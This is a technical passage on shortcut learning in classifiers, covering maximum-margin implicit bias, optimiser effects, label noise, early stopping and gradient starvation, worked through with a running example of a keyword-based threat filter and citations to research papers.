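In the maximum-margin solution, every margin must reach a minimum size, but some can be much larger than others. A classifier that uses only the perfect cue gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their data model with fewer dimensions than examples, no other linear classifier gives equal margins. Using the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others, and there are too few noise weights to cancel the differences in every example.

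They therefore designed losses that penalise a margin for being too large. One of them replaces the margin $m$ in the logistic loss with

$$m\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}\right),$$

which rises until $m$ is a little larger than $T$ and then falls again. Training thus pushes all margins towards the same finite value. A second loss follows the logistic loss up to a threshold and then rises as its mirror image. The other two add a penalty to the logistic loss, based on either the square of the model's score $f$ or $\log(1+f^2)$. The squared penalty was already known as spectral decoupling, a method that Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from a different theory.

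On the artificial data, these losses raised test accuracy to 100 per cent or close to it. They did the same for a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, which had scored below 40 per cent with the ordinary loss. Penalising the length of the weights was much less effective. At best, it brought the linear model to about 50 per cent in a version of the task with 800 dimensions, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy. That makes sense if a tight limit on the weights favours the cue with the larger scale.

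Puli and colleagues also tested the losses on Waterbirds and two other data sets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over two runs, with ranges covering the four losses.

| Loss and tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
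|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| New losses, tuned with group labels | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary loss, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| New losses, tuned without group labels | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses improved on ordinary training on every data set, and the advantage on CelebA was largest when the validation data had no group labels. This is good evidence that limiting margins helps, but weaker evidence that approaching a maximum margin caused the problem. The best ordinary model on CelebA came from the thirteenth pass through the data, when its loss was still about 0.4, so we can infer little about it from the theorem about the limit. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) moved the ordinary model's worst-group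 accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both also keep margins from growing.

### Whether training gets near the limit

Ordinary training usually stops long before the direction of the weights has settled. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images for 4,000 passes. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the error rate on validation images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. But the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because growing weights increase the probability the network assigns to its remaining wrong answers. Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have ended training very early.

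A classifier may get close to the maximum margin only after its training loss becomes extremely small. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), Lyu and Li trained a small convolutional network on MNIST. After 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, was about 0.00018. When they instead raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below $10^{-800}$.

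A model can have useful margins without being near the maximum-margin solution. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) cites a proof by Shamir that gradient descent soon gives a large share of the training examples a large enough margin for good accuracy on i.i.d. data. This may not be reassuring for shortcut learning, because the remaining examples could be the conflict examples.

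The limit also depends on the optimiser. Many networks train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so that all weights move at similar speeds. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data Adam maximises the smallest margin for a fixed size of the largest weight (the max-norm) instead of a fixed Euclidean length. In the example with two perfect cues, this gives both cues the same weight. The larger cue then supplies 10/11 of the margin, or 91 per cent, compared with 99 per cent under the Euclidean constraint, and it still decides the prediction when the cues disagree.

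The change matters more for the data of Puli and colleagues. If no weight may exceed 1, the perfect cue can add at most 1 to a margin and the shortcut at most 10, but all 298 noise weights can reach 1 at once. Using noise to fit conflict examples is therefore much easier than under the Euclidean measure. This might explain the experiment's result if the experiment used Adam. Puli and colleagues did use AdamW, a close relative, for the version with a weight penalty.

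They also cite proofs that Adam has the same limit as gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues point out that those proofs depend on a tiny constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this change takes. If the step size falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the updates come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$, but the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin at that point. When the max-norm and Euclidean maximum-margin solutions differ, getting close to the Euclidean one takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, and $1/\epsilon$ is 100 million at the usual setting. The max-norm result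 is therefore probably the better guide to most practical training runs.

That result assumes that each step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam uses one example at a time, it converges instead to the Euclidean solution on some specially constructed data sets.

### Deep networks

The theory extends to deep networks, but says less about which cues they use. Lyu and Li studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) and no residual connections, and $L$ is then the number of layers. Because the output grows with the weights, the relevant quantity is the normalised margin,

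$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_n\, y_n f(x_n;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^{L}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $f$ for the network's output. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases again. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin.

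Those conditions guarantee the largest possible margin in a linear classifier but not in a deep network, where, Vardi notes, a point satisfying them may not even be a local optimum.

The margin in these theorems is also relative to the size of the network's weights, and different architectures need different weights to compute the same function. Vardi describes how the architecture matters even in networks without activation functions, which can only compute linear functions. Fully connected networks of this kind still approach the Euclidean maximum-margin solution. But if each layer only multiplies each input by a separate weight, training favours solutions that use few inputs. With two such layers, the margin is relative to the sum of the absolute weights of the resulting linear function, so in the example with two perfect cues, the larger cue gets all the weight.

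This preference may appear only very late in training. Vardi reports that some of these networks, if their initial weights were large, still behave according to the Euclidean measure when trained to a fixed loss such as $10^{-10}$.

Recent work has relaxed some assumptions about the network and the optimiser. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the results to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including many with residual connections. The normalised margin again rises almost steadily, and the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point. These results hold only once the training loss has fallen below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity.

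Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that the optimiser still determines which margin training favours. Adam without its small constant favours the max-norm margin. Muon, a newer optimiser that updates whole weight matrices, favours a margin that depends on the largest factor by which any weight matrix can stretch its input. Their proofs assume that the learning rate falls gradually and that the direction of the weights converges. They also exclude ordinary ReLU networks, whose activation function has a kink at zero.

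None of these results predicts how much a deep network will rely on a given cue. That depends on more than how well each cue separates the inputs, and some networks rely on a simple cue with a small margin when a more complex one offers a larger margin.

All of these theorems also require the model to fit every training example. A large network can often do this even when some labels are wrong. The maximum-margin problem then requires a positive margin on mislabeled examples just as it does on correctly labeled ones, even if the model must use some accidental detail of the input to achieve it. A smaller model may be unable to separate the data, as with the threat filter and its six cues. The derivation then fails at its first step, because the loss can't fall to zero and there is no maximum-margin solution for the weights to approach.

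## Non-separable data and the weighing of noisy cues

When no setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, large weights lead to a high loss. Doubling the weights doubles the negative margin of each misclassified example, which roughly doubles the logistic loss on those that are badly misclassified. Gradient descent therefore usually settles at finite weights, and the weight of each cue depends on how often the cue is wrong.

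The simplest case is a filter that uses only the word "kill". Suppose the keyword, coded +1 or −1, points to the right class in 900 of 1,000 messages and to the wrong one in 100. A weight $w$ gives the 900 a margin of $w$ and the 100 a margin of $-w$, and training stops moving the weight when the two groups pull equally hard in opposite directions:

$$\frac{900}{1+e^{w}}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-w}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{w}=9 .$$

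The weight settles at $\ln 9\approx 2.2$, the log-odds that the keyword is right. This score corresponds to a probability of 90 per cent, which matches the keyword's accuracy. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar data set with $n-1$ examples on one side and a single exception on the other, where the optimum is $\ln(n-1)$. Without the exception there is no finite optimum, and the weight grows without limit.

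### The theorem of Ji and Telgarsky

A training set can contain both separable and non-separable data. Ji and Telgarsky worked out what gradient descent does in this general case in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018), published in 2019 as *The implicit bias of gradient descent on nonseparable data*.

The training set splits into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive margin and gives no example a negative one. Adding up one such vector for each example in the separable part gives a vector that classifies the whole part correctly and gives every remaining example a margin of exactly zero. Any weights that classify one of the remaining examples correctly misclassify another, so the loss on these examples has a unique finite minimizer $\bar v$ among their linear combinations.

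Gradient descent then approaches the ray

$$\bar v+r\,\bar u,\qquad r\to\infty ,$$

where $\bar u$ is the maximum-margin direction for the separable part, chosen among the directions that give the remainder a score of zero. The distance $r$ along the ray grows in proportion to $\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Either part may be empty. If the remainder is empty, the theorem reduces to the result for separable data, and if the separable part is empty, the weights converge to $\bar v$.

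In the mixed case, the direction of the weight vector converges to $\bar u$. But if an input has a score of zero along $\bar u$, its predicted class depends entirely on the finite part $\bar v$, however large the component along $\bar u$ becomes.

The two parts also converge at different speeds. With steps that shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, the squared distance to $\bar v$ falls at least as fast as $(\ln t)^2/\sqrt t$, up to a constant. The squared distance between the weights' direction and $\bar u$ is guaranteed to fall only as fast as $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. For fully separable data and the closely related exponential loss, Bao (2026) proved in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that the weights can roughly align with the maximum-margin direction much sooner.

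### Rare words

In text, a rare word can create a separable part by itself. Suppose "garrotte" appears in three of 10,000 training messages, all of them threats, and the filter codes it as 1 when present and 0 when absent. A weight vector that is positive for "garrotte" and zero for everything else gives those three messages a positive margin and all others a margin of zero, so the three belong to the separable part. If the other messages overlap thoroughly, $\bar u$ points along the "garrotte" weight alone, which keeps growing while the weights of the common cues converge.

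The growth is slow because only three messages drive it. If the other cues cancel out in those messages, gradient descent on the average loss with steps of size 1 gives a weight $w$ that satisfies

$$w+e^{w}\approx 1+\frac{3t}{10{,}000} .$$

After about 34,000 steps, the weight passes 2.2, the value for a keyword that is right 90 per cent of the time. It reaches 5.7 after a million steps and 8.0 after ten million. By then, a harmless message about a crime novel would need very strong evidence from other cues to get past the filter. Predictions for messages without the word don't change, because the weight adds nothing to their scores.

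Three messages are weak evidence that a word predicts the class. If half of all messages are threats, a word with no connection to threats that occurs in three messages has a one in four chance of appearing in only one class. Among 1,000 such words, about 250 would look like perfect cues. If "garrotte" also appeared in one harmless message, and the other cues again cancelled out, its weight would stop growing and settle at $\ln 3\approx 1.1$.

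Statisticians face the same problem when they weight experts' votes by track record. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, note that an expert who has never erred in a small sample gets an infinite log-odds weight. For small samples, they analyse a cautious alternative that weights each expert by the observed success rate minus one half. Its weights stay finite, but it can't take full advantage of a single expert who really is almost always right.

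### Three cues that err independently

Consider a strong cue with predictivity 0.9 and two weaker ones with predictivity 0.8. The classes are equally common, and the cues err independently of one another. Every combination of cue values then occurs in both classes, so with enough data the separable part is empty and the optimum is finite. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the label is +1 are a product with one factor per cue, and their logarithm is

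$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\sum_i x_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the predictivity of cue $i$. The average logistic loss is lowest when the score equals these log-odds for every input. Since they are a weighted sum of the cues, a linear classifier can match them exactly, and its weights are $\ln 9\approx 2.20$, $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ and $\ln 4$.

The two weak cues together contribute 2.77, so they outweigh the strong cue when they agree. If the strong cue indicates a threat and both weak cues indicate a harmless message, the odds of a threat are 9 to 16, a probability of 36 per cent. Berend and Kontorovich credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with proving that no other rule based on such independent votes is more accurate.

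With these predictivities, the rule is equivalent to a majority vote. It is right when at least two of the three cues are right, which happens with probability $0.9\times0.96+0.1\times0.64=0.928$. The table shows what happens if the strong cue becomes less reliable after training while the weights stay fixed. The classifier that uses only the two weak cues breaks ties at random.

| Predictivity of the strong cue at test time | All three cues, log-odds weights | Strong cue alone | Two weak cues alone |
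|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in training | 92.8% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 (random) | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 (mostly reversed) | 67.2% | 10% | 80% |

The log-odds classifier is much more robust than one that uses only the strong cue, although it was not designed for the shift. It still loses accuracy because it follows the strong cue whenever the weak cues disagree with one another. When the strong cue is wrong, the classifier is right only 64 per cent of the time.

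This protection requires that the weaker cues together can outweigh the strong one. Two cues with predictivity $q$ can do so only if $(q/(1-q))^2$ exceeds 9, so $q$ must be above 0.75. Two cues with predictivity 0.7 have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the strong cue's 2.20. The optimal classifier then makes the same decisions as the strong cue alone, and its accuracy falls to 50 and 10 per cent under the two shifts. A third cue with predictivity 0.7 would raise the combined weight to 2.54, enough to outweigh the strong cue.

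For the threat filter with its keyword and five signs of intent, the same calculation gives log-odds weights of $\ln 9$ for the keyword and $\ln 4$ for each sign. These weights produce the same decisions as the optimal filter with keyword weight 2, so logistic regression trained to convergence on the six cues would show no shortcut bias. If a real classifier gives the keyword too much weight, the cause must be something this calculation leaves out.

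### Why rescaling a cue makes no difference at the optimum

Multiplying a cue by ten divides its optimal weight by ten and leaves its contribution to the score unchanged. This is because the logistic loss depends on the weights only through the scores, and rescaling the cue does not change the set of possible scoring functions. If one of those functions has the lowest loss before rescaling, it also has the lowest loss afterward.

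On separable data, gradient descent favours short weight vectors, which is why the larger cue dominated in the maximum-margin example with two perfect cues. When the classes overlap, the loss itself determines the solution, and the length of the weight vector plays no role. If the data are only partly separable, scale still matters within the separable part. For example, if two rare words appear in exactly the same three threats, the word coded with the larger value gets more of the growing weight.

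### Cue errors and wrong labels

A keyword can disagree with the recorded label in 10 per cent of messages for two reasons. The keyword may be misleading, as in "this heat will kill me", or the label may be wrong. These cases can't be told apart from the keyword and the labels alone. In both, the keyword's weight would be $\ln 9$ if it were the only cue, but the two cases have opposite effects on the other cues.

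Start with a classifier that gives the keyword its weight of $\ln 9$ and all other cues zero. Add a sign of intent that matches the true label 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the keyword or the recorded label is right. The 900 examples on which the keyword agrees with the recorded label pull with strength 0.1 each, and the 100 on which it disagrees pull with strength 0.9 each. What matters is the direction in which each group pulls the sign's weight:

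- With **cue errors**, all recorded labels are correct, so the sign agrees with them 80 per cent of the time in both groups. The net pull is $900\times0.1\times0.6+100\times0.9\times0.6=54+54=108$, and the sign gains weight.
- With **label noise**, the keyword always equals the true label and the 100 disagreements are flipped labels. The sign agrees with a flipped label only 20 per cent of the time, so that group pulls the other way. The net pull is $54-54=0$, and the sign's weight stays at zero.

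The result for label noise holds for any number of other cues. Let $z$ be a cue that always equals the true label, and let each label be flipped at random with probability $\eta<1/2$. Once $z$ is known, the other cues carry no further information about the recorded label, so

$$\ln\frac{P(\tilde y=+1\mid z,x)}{P(\tilde y=-1\mid z,x)}=z\,\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta},$$

where $\tilde y$ is the recorded label and $x$ stands for the other cues. The optimal score contains only $z$. Without noise, the same cue would also have received all the weight, provided the other cues could not separate the data. Random label noise keeps its weight finite but gives the model no reason to use anything else. If $z$ is a shortcut and its predictivity later falls to 0.1, accuracy falls to 10 per cent.

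Random label noise can increase reliance on a strong cue when every cue sometimes errs. In the earlier example with three cues of predictivity 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels caps the probability of any recorded label at $1-\eta$, even when all three cues agree. The true odds for the recorded labels are then no longer a weighted sum of the cues, so a linear classifier can only approximate them. At 10 per cent noise, minimising its expected loss gives weights of about 1.14, 0.60 and 0.60, so the two weak cues together only just outweigh the strong one. Above about 13.5 per cent, they no longer do. At 20 per cent, the weights are about 0.76, 0.35 and 0.35, and the classifier follows the strong cue on every example. Its accuracy on correctly labelled data falls from 92.8 to 90 per cent, and a shift in the strong cue affects it as if the weak cues didn't exist. A model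 that can also use the product of the three cues avoids this because it can represent the capped odds exactly.

The worst case for linear classifiers is much more severe. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their 2010 theorem about random label noise. For any noise rate between 0 and 50 per cent, there is a data set of three distinct points that some linear classifier labels perfectly, but minimising the logistic loss on the noisy labels gives a classifier that is wrong half the time on clean labels. The theorem also covers a family of other convex losses. It doesn't contradict the derivation for $z$, which relies on a cue with only two values. The theorem's three points lie at different distances from the boundary, so no linear score can match the noisy odds on all of them.

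The effect of label noise also depends on whether the errors are random. If annotators sometimes labelled messages as threats because they noticed the word "kill", the keyword would predict the mistakes as well as the correct labels. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a related regression problem, in which the label depends on the intended signal plus noise, and the shortcut depends on the recorded label, including its errors, plus noise of its own. In a two-layer linear network, training is guaranteed to learn useful features of the intended signal only if the label's noise is smaller than the shortcut's own noise.

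All these calculations assume that the model can't fit the flipped labels one by one. A large model can, which makes the noisy data separable and brings back the preference for short weight vectors. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) prove that random label noise can then increase a model's preference for a shortcut. But when they added label noise to real benchmark data, they found no clear evidence that training methods designed to resist shortcuts did better than ordinary training.

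### Data that only need a curved boundary

A linear classifier can also fail on data with perfect labels and no overlap. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study the smallest example, in which 0 belongs to one class and −1 and 1 belong to the other. No single cut-off separates the classes, just as no single length cut-off could pick out threats that are either very short or very long. Logistic regression with a constant term gives the input zero weight and assigns every point a probability of two thirds for the class containing −1 and 1, as if a third of the labels were noise.

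A network with two ReLU units can separate the points, and the maximum-margin behaviour then returns. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, if the weights stay within a certain region, the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$ and the boundaries move to $-1/2$ and $1/2$, halfway between the classes. Whether training succeeds depends on the initial weights and the step size. If the weights enter a region where both units are inactive on all three points, training cannot move them out.

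The distinction matters for shortcuts because a complex intended signal can be useless to a linear model. "I will hurt you" and "I won't spare you" are threats, while "I won't hurt you" and "I will spare you" are not. If all four are equally common, neither the verb nor the negation predicts the label by itself, though together they determine it. If a keyword is also right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the wording, a linear classifier gives it a weight of $\ln 9$ and gives the verb and the negation zero. The keyword is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the classifier still ignores the wording because it cannot represent the interaction between verb and negation.

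A more flexible model could classify all these messages correctly, including new ones. If the classes truly overlap, no model can do so, although a flexible one may still memorise the training set. Accuracy on new data is therefore a better guide than training accuracy to which problem one has.

### Correlated cues

Berend and Kontorovich describe independence as the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds weights. If the two weak cues are always right or wrong together, for example because both depend on whether the message names a street, they carry only as much information as one cue. Gradient descent starting from zero then gives each a weight of half of $\ln 4$, about 0.69, and the prediction always follows the strong cue. Accuracy is 90 per cent, and it falls to 50 and 10 per cent under the shifts in the table. If the signals that point to the intended answer tend to fail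 on the same messages, counting them therefore overstates how well they protect against a shortcut.

### Penalties and early stopping

Most training penalises large weights or stops before reaching the optimum, and either one makes the scale of the cues matter again. Under a very strong penalty on the squared length of the weights, the solution is proportional to the first step of gradient descent from zero. A strong cue coded as +10 and −10 then decides every case, as in the threat filter after one such step, while in the usual coding the two weak cues can still outweigh it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) identifies similar factors in regularised linear regression, where reliance on a shortcut depends on the strength of the penalty, how closely the shortcut correlates with the intended signal, and how much the shortcut varies.

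Early stopping has a similar effect. When the strong cue is multiplied by ten and the step size is 0.08, close to the largest that classical theory guarantees to be safe, the weak cues need about 250 steps before they can together outweigh the strong one. With the usual coding, they can do so after the first step.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares early stopping with the penalty for smooth convex losses in general. At matching points, the weight vector from early stopping is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the one from the penalty, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. That is close enough to explain why the techniques often behave alike, but a 45-degree difference still allows quite different weights on individual cues.

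Stopping training early can also help. Wu and colleagues consider classes that overlap in the population but are separable in the training sample, because the model has more weights than examples. With the best stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows, but if training continues indefinitely, the loss on new data tends to infinity. For a broad set of such problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The stopping time in their proof depends on the true weights, so in practice one has to estimate it, for instance from held-out data.

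In *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data*, Telgarsky (2022) simulated training on two common points, drawn 90 per cent of the time, and two rare ones. The weights first moved towards a solution with small norm and low average loss, and after 400 steps they had only begun to turn towards the maximum-margin direction. An early-stopped classifier may therefore reflect the frequency of different examples more than either limit theorem suggests.

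### Large steps

The theorem of Ji and Telgarsky assumes steps of at most 1 on inputs of length at most 1. This limit on step size is unnecessary on separable data. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved under mild conditions on the data that gradient descent with any constant step size reaches the maximum-margin direction. The loss may oscillate at first, but it eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$. The result depends on the logistic loss, whose gradient on any one example is bounded. Under the exponential loss, large steps can make the weights oscillate with growing errors.

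When classes overlap, training can fail to converge if its steps are too large. The optimum is stable against small disturbances for steps up to $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss at the optimum. For the filter with only the keyword, $\lambda=0.9\times0.1=0.09$, so this limit is about 22, while classical theory guarantees convergence for steps below 8. In experiments by Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, steps above $2/\lambda$ made the weights alternate between two values, then cycle through more values as the steps grew, and finally move chaotically.

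Even below that threshold, convergence can depend on the starting point. With a single weight, steps up to $1/\lambda$ always lead to the optimum, but for any larger step there is a data set on which some starting points lead to an endless cycle. With two or more weights, such data sets exist for steps at any fraction of $2/\lambda$. These data sets rely on a few enormous examples, so Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, asked whether giving all examples the same length would prevent cycles. It does with a single weight, so the keyword filter converges for every step below 22. Cycles remain possible with two or more weights, although the counterexamples are still extremely skewed. Coding messages with +1 and −1 gives them all the same length, but in that case the coding alone does not rule out cycles.

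For ordinary logistic regression, cycling is easy to avoid by taking smaller steps. If training does cycle, the classifier's weighting of its cues keeps changing, so how much it relies on a shortcut may depend on when training stops.

### Signals the model has yet to extract

The log-odds weights apply to cues that the model receives directly as inputs. A network that reads raw text must first learn to recognise a grievance or a condition, and may do so imperfectly. Suppose it misreads each of the two weak cues in a fraction $m$ of messages, at random. A cue with predictivity 0.8 then has an effective predictivity of $0.8-0.6m$. Once $m$ exceeds about 8 per cent, this falls below 0.75, and the combined weight of the two cues no longer exceeds the keyword's.

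Low availability thus acts like additional cue error. At that stage of training, the network can do no better than rely on the keyword, given what it can extract, even though the text contains enough information for a better rule. The weights can improve only if the network learns to extract the signs more accurately. As in the calculation for cue errors, about half of the pull towards the signs comes from the tenth of messages for which the keyword is wrong, and the other half comes from the rest.

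## The order in which cues are learned

The log-odds weights and the maximum-margin solution both describe where training ends up if it runs long enough. Engineers usually stop earlier, when a network may have learned some cues fully and others hardly at all. The network's reliance on each cue at that point depends on which cues it learned first and how much they slowed the learning of the rest.

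### Stopping before the limit

Even a linear model with access to a perfect cue can follow a shortcut for a while. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider data like those in the earlier example, where the perfect cue is the intended signal and the larger, noisy cue is the shortcut. Gradient descent converges in the limit to the maximum-margin classifier, which ignores this shortcut. But long before then, it puts weight on the shortcut because conflict examples are in the minority, an imbalance that Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew.

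In that example, if the weights start at zero and the step size is 0.05, the shortcut contributes ±2 to the score after one step and the intended signal ±0.025. The model gets every conflict example wrong for about the first 200 steps, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. After that it classifies everything correctly, but the shortcut's share of the score on examples where the two cues agree takes about 660,000 steps to fall to a tenth.

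### How one cue slows another

Examples with large margins contribute little to the gradient, so once a cue gives most examples a large margin, little gradient remains for learning other cues. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

The threat filter shows how large the effect is. Take the keyword, with predictivity 0.9, and a single sign of intent $s$, with predictivity 0.8. The average gradient towards the sign is

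$$g=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y\,s}{1+e^{m}}\right],$$

where $m$ is the margin. Before training, every margin is zero and every example pulls with strength 0.5, so $g=0.5\times(0.8-0.2)=0.30$. Once the keyword's weight has reached $\ln 9$, $g$ is only 0.108, which is the net pull of 108 per 1,000 messages calculated in the previous section.

Once a first cue with predictivity $p$ has reached its log-odds weight, the gradient is $4p(1-p)$ times its initial value. This factor is 0.36 at $p=0.9$ and 0.04 at $p=0.99$. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive this factor for a two-layer network, assuming that one part of the network has learned the shortcut optimally and the output of the rest is still close to zero.

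If the keyword is never wrong, its weight $w$ keeps growing and the gradient towards the sign, $0.6/(1+e^{w})$, approaches zero. If the keyword always matches the true label but a random 10% of the recorded labels are wrong, that gradient is exactly zero at the optimum, as in the earlier comparison of cue errors and label noise.

A network may need many steps to learn to extract a sign from raw text, so the total gradient towards the sign over training also matters. Whenever the keyword equals the true label, the gradient towards the sign is 0.6 times the gradient towards the keyword at every step, so the total is 0.6 times the keyword's weight. The table gives the figures for steps of size 1, as long as the sign contributes nothing to the score.

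| Keyword and labels | Gradient towards the sign at the start | Gradient after a million steps | Total pull over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword wrong in 10% of messages, labels correct | 0.30 | 0.108 | About 108,000 |
| Keyword never wrong, labels correct | 0.30 | 0.0000006 | 8.3 |
| Keyword equals the true label, 10% of labels wrong | 0.24 | 0 | 1.3 |

Without the keyword, the sign would get a pull of 8.3 in about 28 steps. Cue errors therefore keep the harder signal learnable, but random label noise does not. Label noise even makes the signal slightly harder to learn, because it stops the keyword's weight from growing, which caps the total pull at 1.3 however long training continues. These figures assume that the network can't memorise individual messages. A large network that memorises the conflict examples also removes their pull.

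### Starvation in experiments

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly allowed a straight line to separate the groups by a narrow margin, and the same network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

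One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two slightly coupled features starves the weaker in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. Their theorem describes the network at the end of training, not how fast it learns. The features are mathematical directions derived from the network's gradients, and they do not necessarily match cues that a person would name.

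Tachet des Combes and colleagues study a class with two cues, one present in every example and the other in only a tenth of them. Neither cue appears in the other class, so either one identifies the class. If training stops once the network is 99.99 per cent confident in examples with the common cue, its confidence in an input that contains only the rare cue is at most 72 per cent. They also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these scored 100 per cent on altered test images and 43.2 per cent on unaltered ones, which shows that its decisions depended on brightness. The experiment doesn't show whether the network had also learned something about the animals but didn't use it.

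Qiu and colleagues trained a network on strings of bits, computing the intended signal and a sometimes incorrect shortcut from different bits. The network saw fresh examples at every step, so it could not memorise them. It eventually learned the intended signal perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with it 99 per cent of the time. Learning time hardly changed at moderate levels of agreement and then rose steeply, much as one would expect from $4p(1-p)$. When the number of training examples was limited, slower learning also meant lower final accuracy.

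The shortcut remained after the network had learned the intended signal. Separate groups of neurons handled the two, and when the shortcut was highly predictive, its neurons kept their weights. Qiu and colleagues note that these neurons take up capacity, so a small network might never learn the intended signal.

A cue can also be reliable but incomplete. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) joined photographs to handwritten digits so that the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, while trucks and dogs appeared with a different digit. The network had to name the object in the photograph. On new combinations, it used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes and the photograph to decide between them. It classified 99 per cent of dogs shown with a 1 as cats. The starvation argument explains this well. The digit already settles whether an animal is a cat or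 a dog, so little training signal remains for learning that distinction from the photograph, but the network still needs the photograph to tell a car from a cat. When Du retrained only the last layer on data without the pairing, accuracy rose from 49.2 to 68.1 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for a network trained on the photographs alone. The original network had therefore learned something about telling cats from dogs and cars from trucks, but less than it could have.

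Some failures on conflict examples are not due to starvation. In one experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong and the digit's colour matched the recorded label about 85 per cent of the time. With the colours mostly reversed at test time, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7 per cent, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0 per cent. The log-odds weight is 1.7 for colour and at most 1.1 for shape, so the best rule for the training data follows colour whenever the two disagree. A network that had learned both cues perfectly would therefore fail in the same way.

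### Simple functions first

Starvation explains why the first cue a network learns matters, but not which cue it learns first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks with linear classifiers throughout training, measuring how much of a network's information about the label was already contained in the linear classifier's answers. On a task that split the ten CIFAR-10 image classes into two groups of five, this share was 80 per cent when the network matched the best linear accuracy. For a random classifier equally informative about the label, it was 31 per cent.

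Several linear classifiers did equally well on that task, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best matched the network, which would tend to raise the 80 per cent figure. The other tasks each had a single best linear classifier, and the pattern was the same. The networks later learned more complex functions while keeping what they shared with the linear classifier. If text classifiers behave similarly, a filter whose training stopped early would have learned "kill" but perhaps not how "won't" changes the meaning of "hurt".

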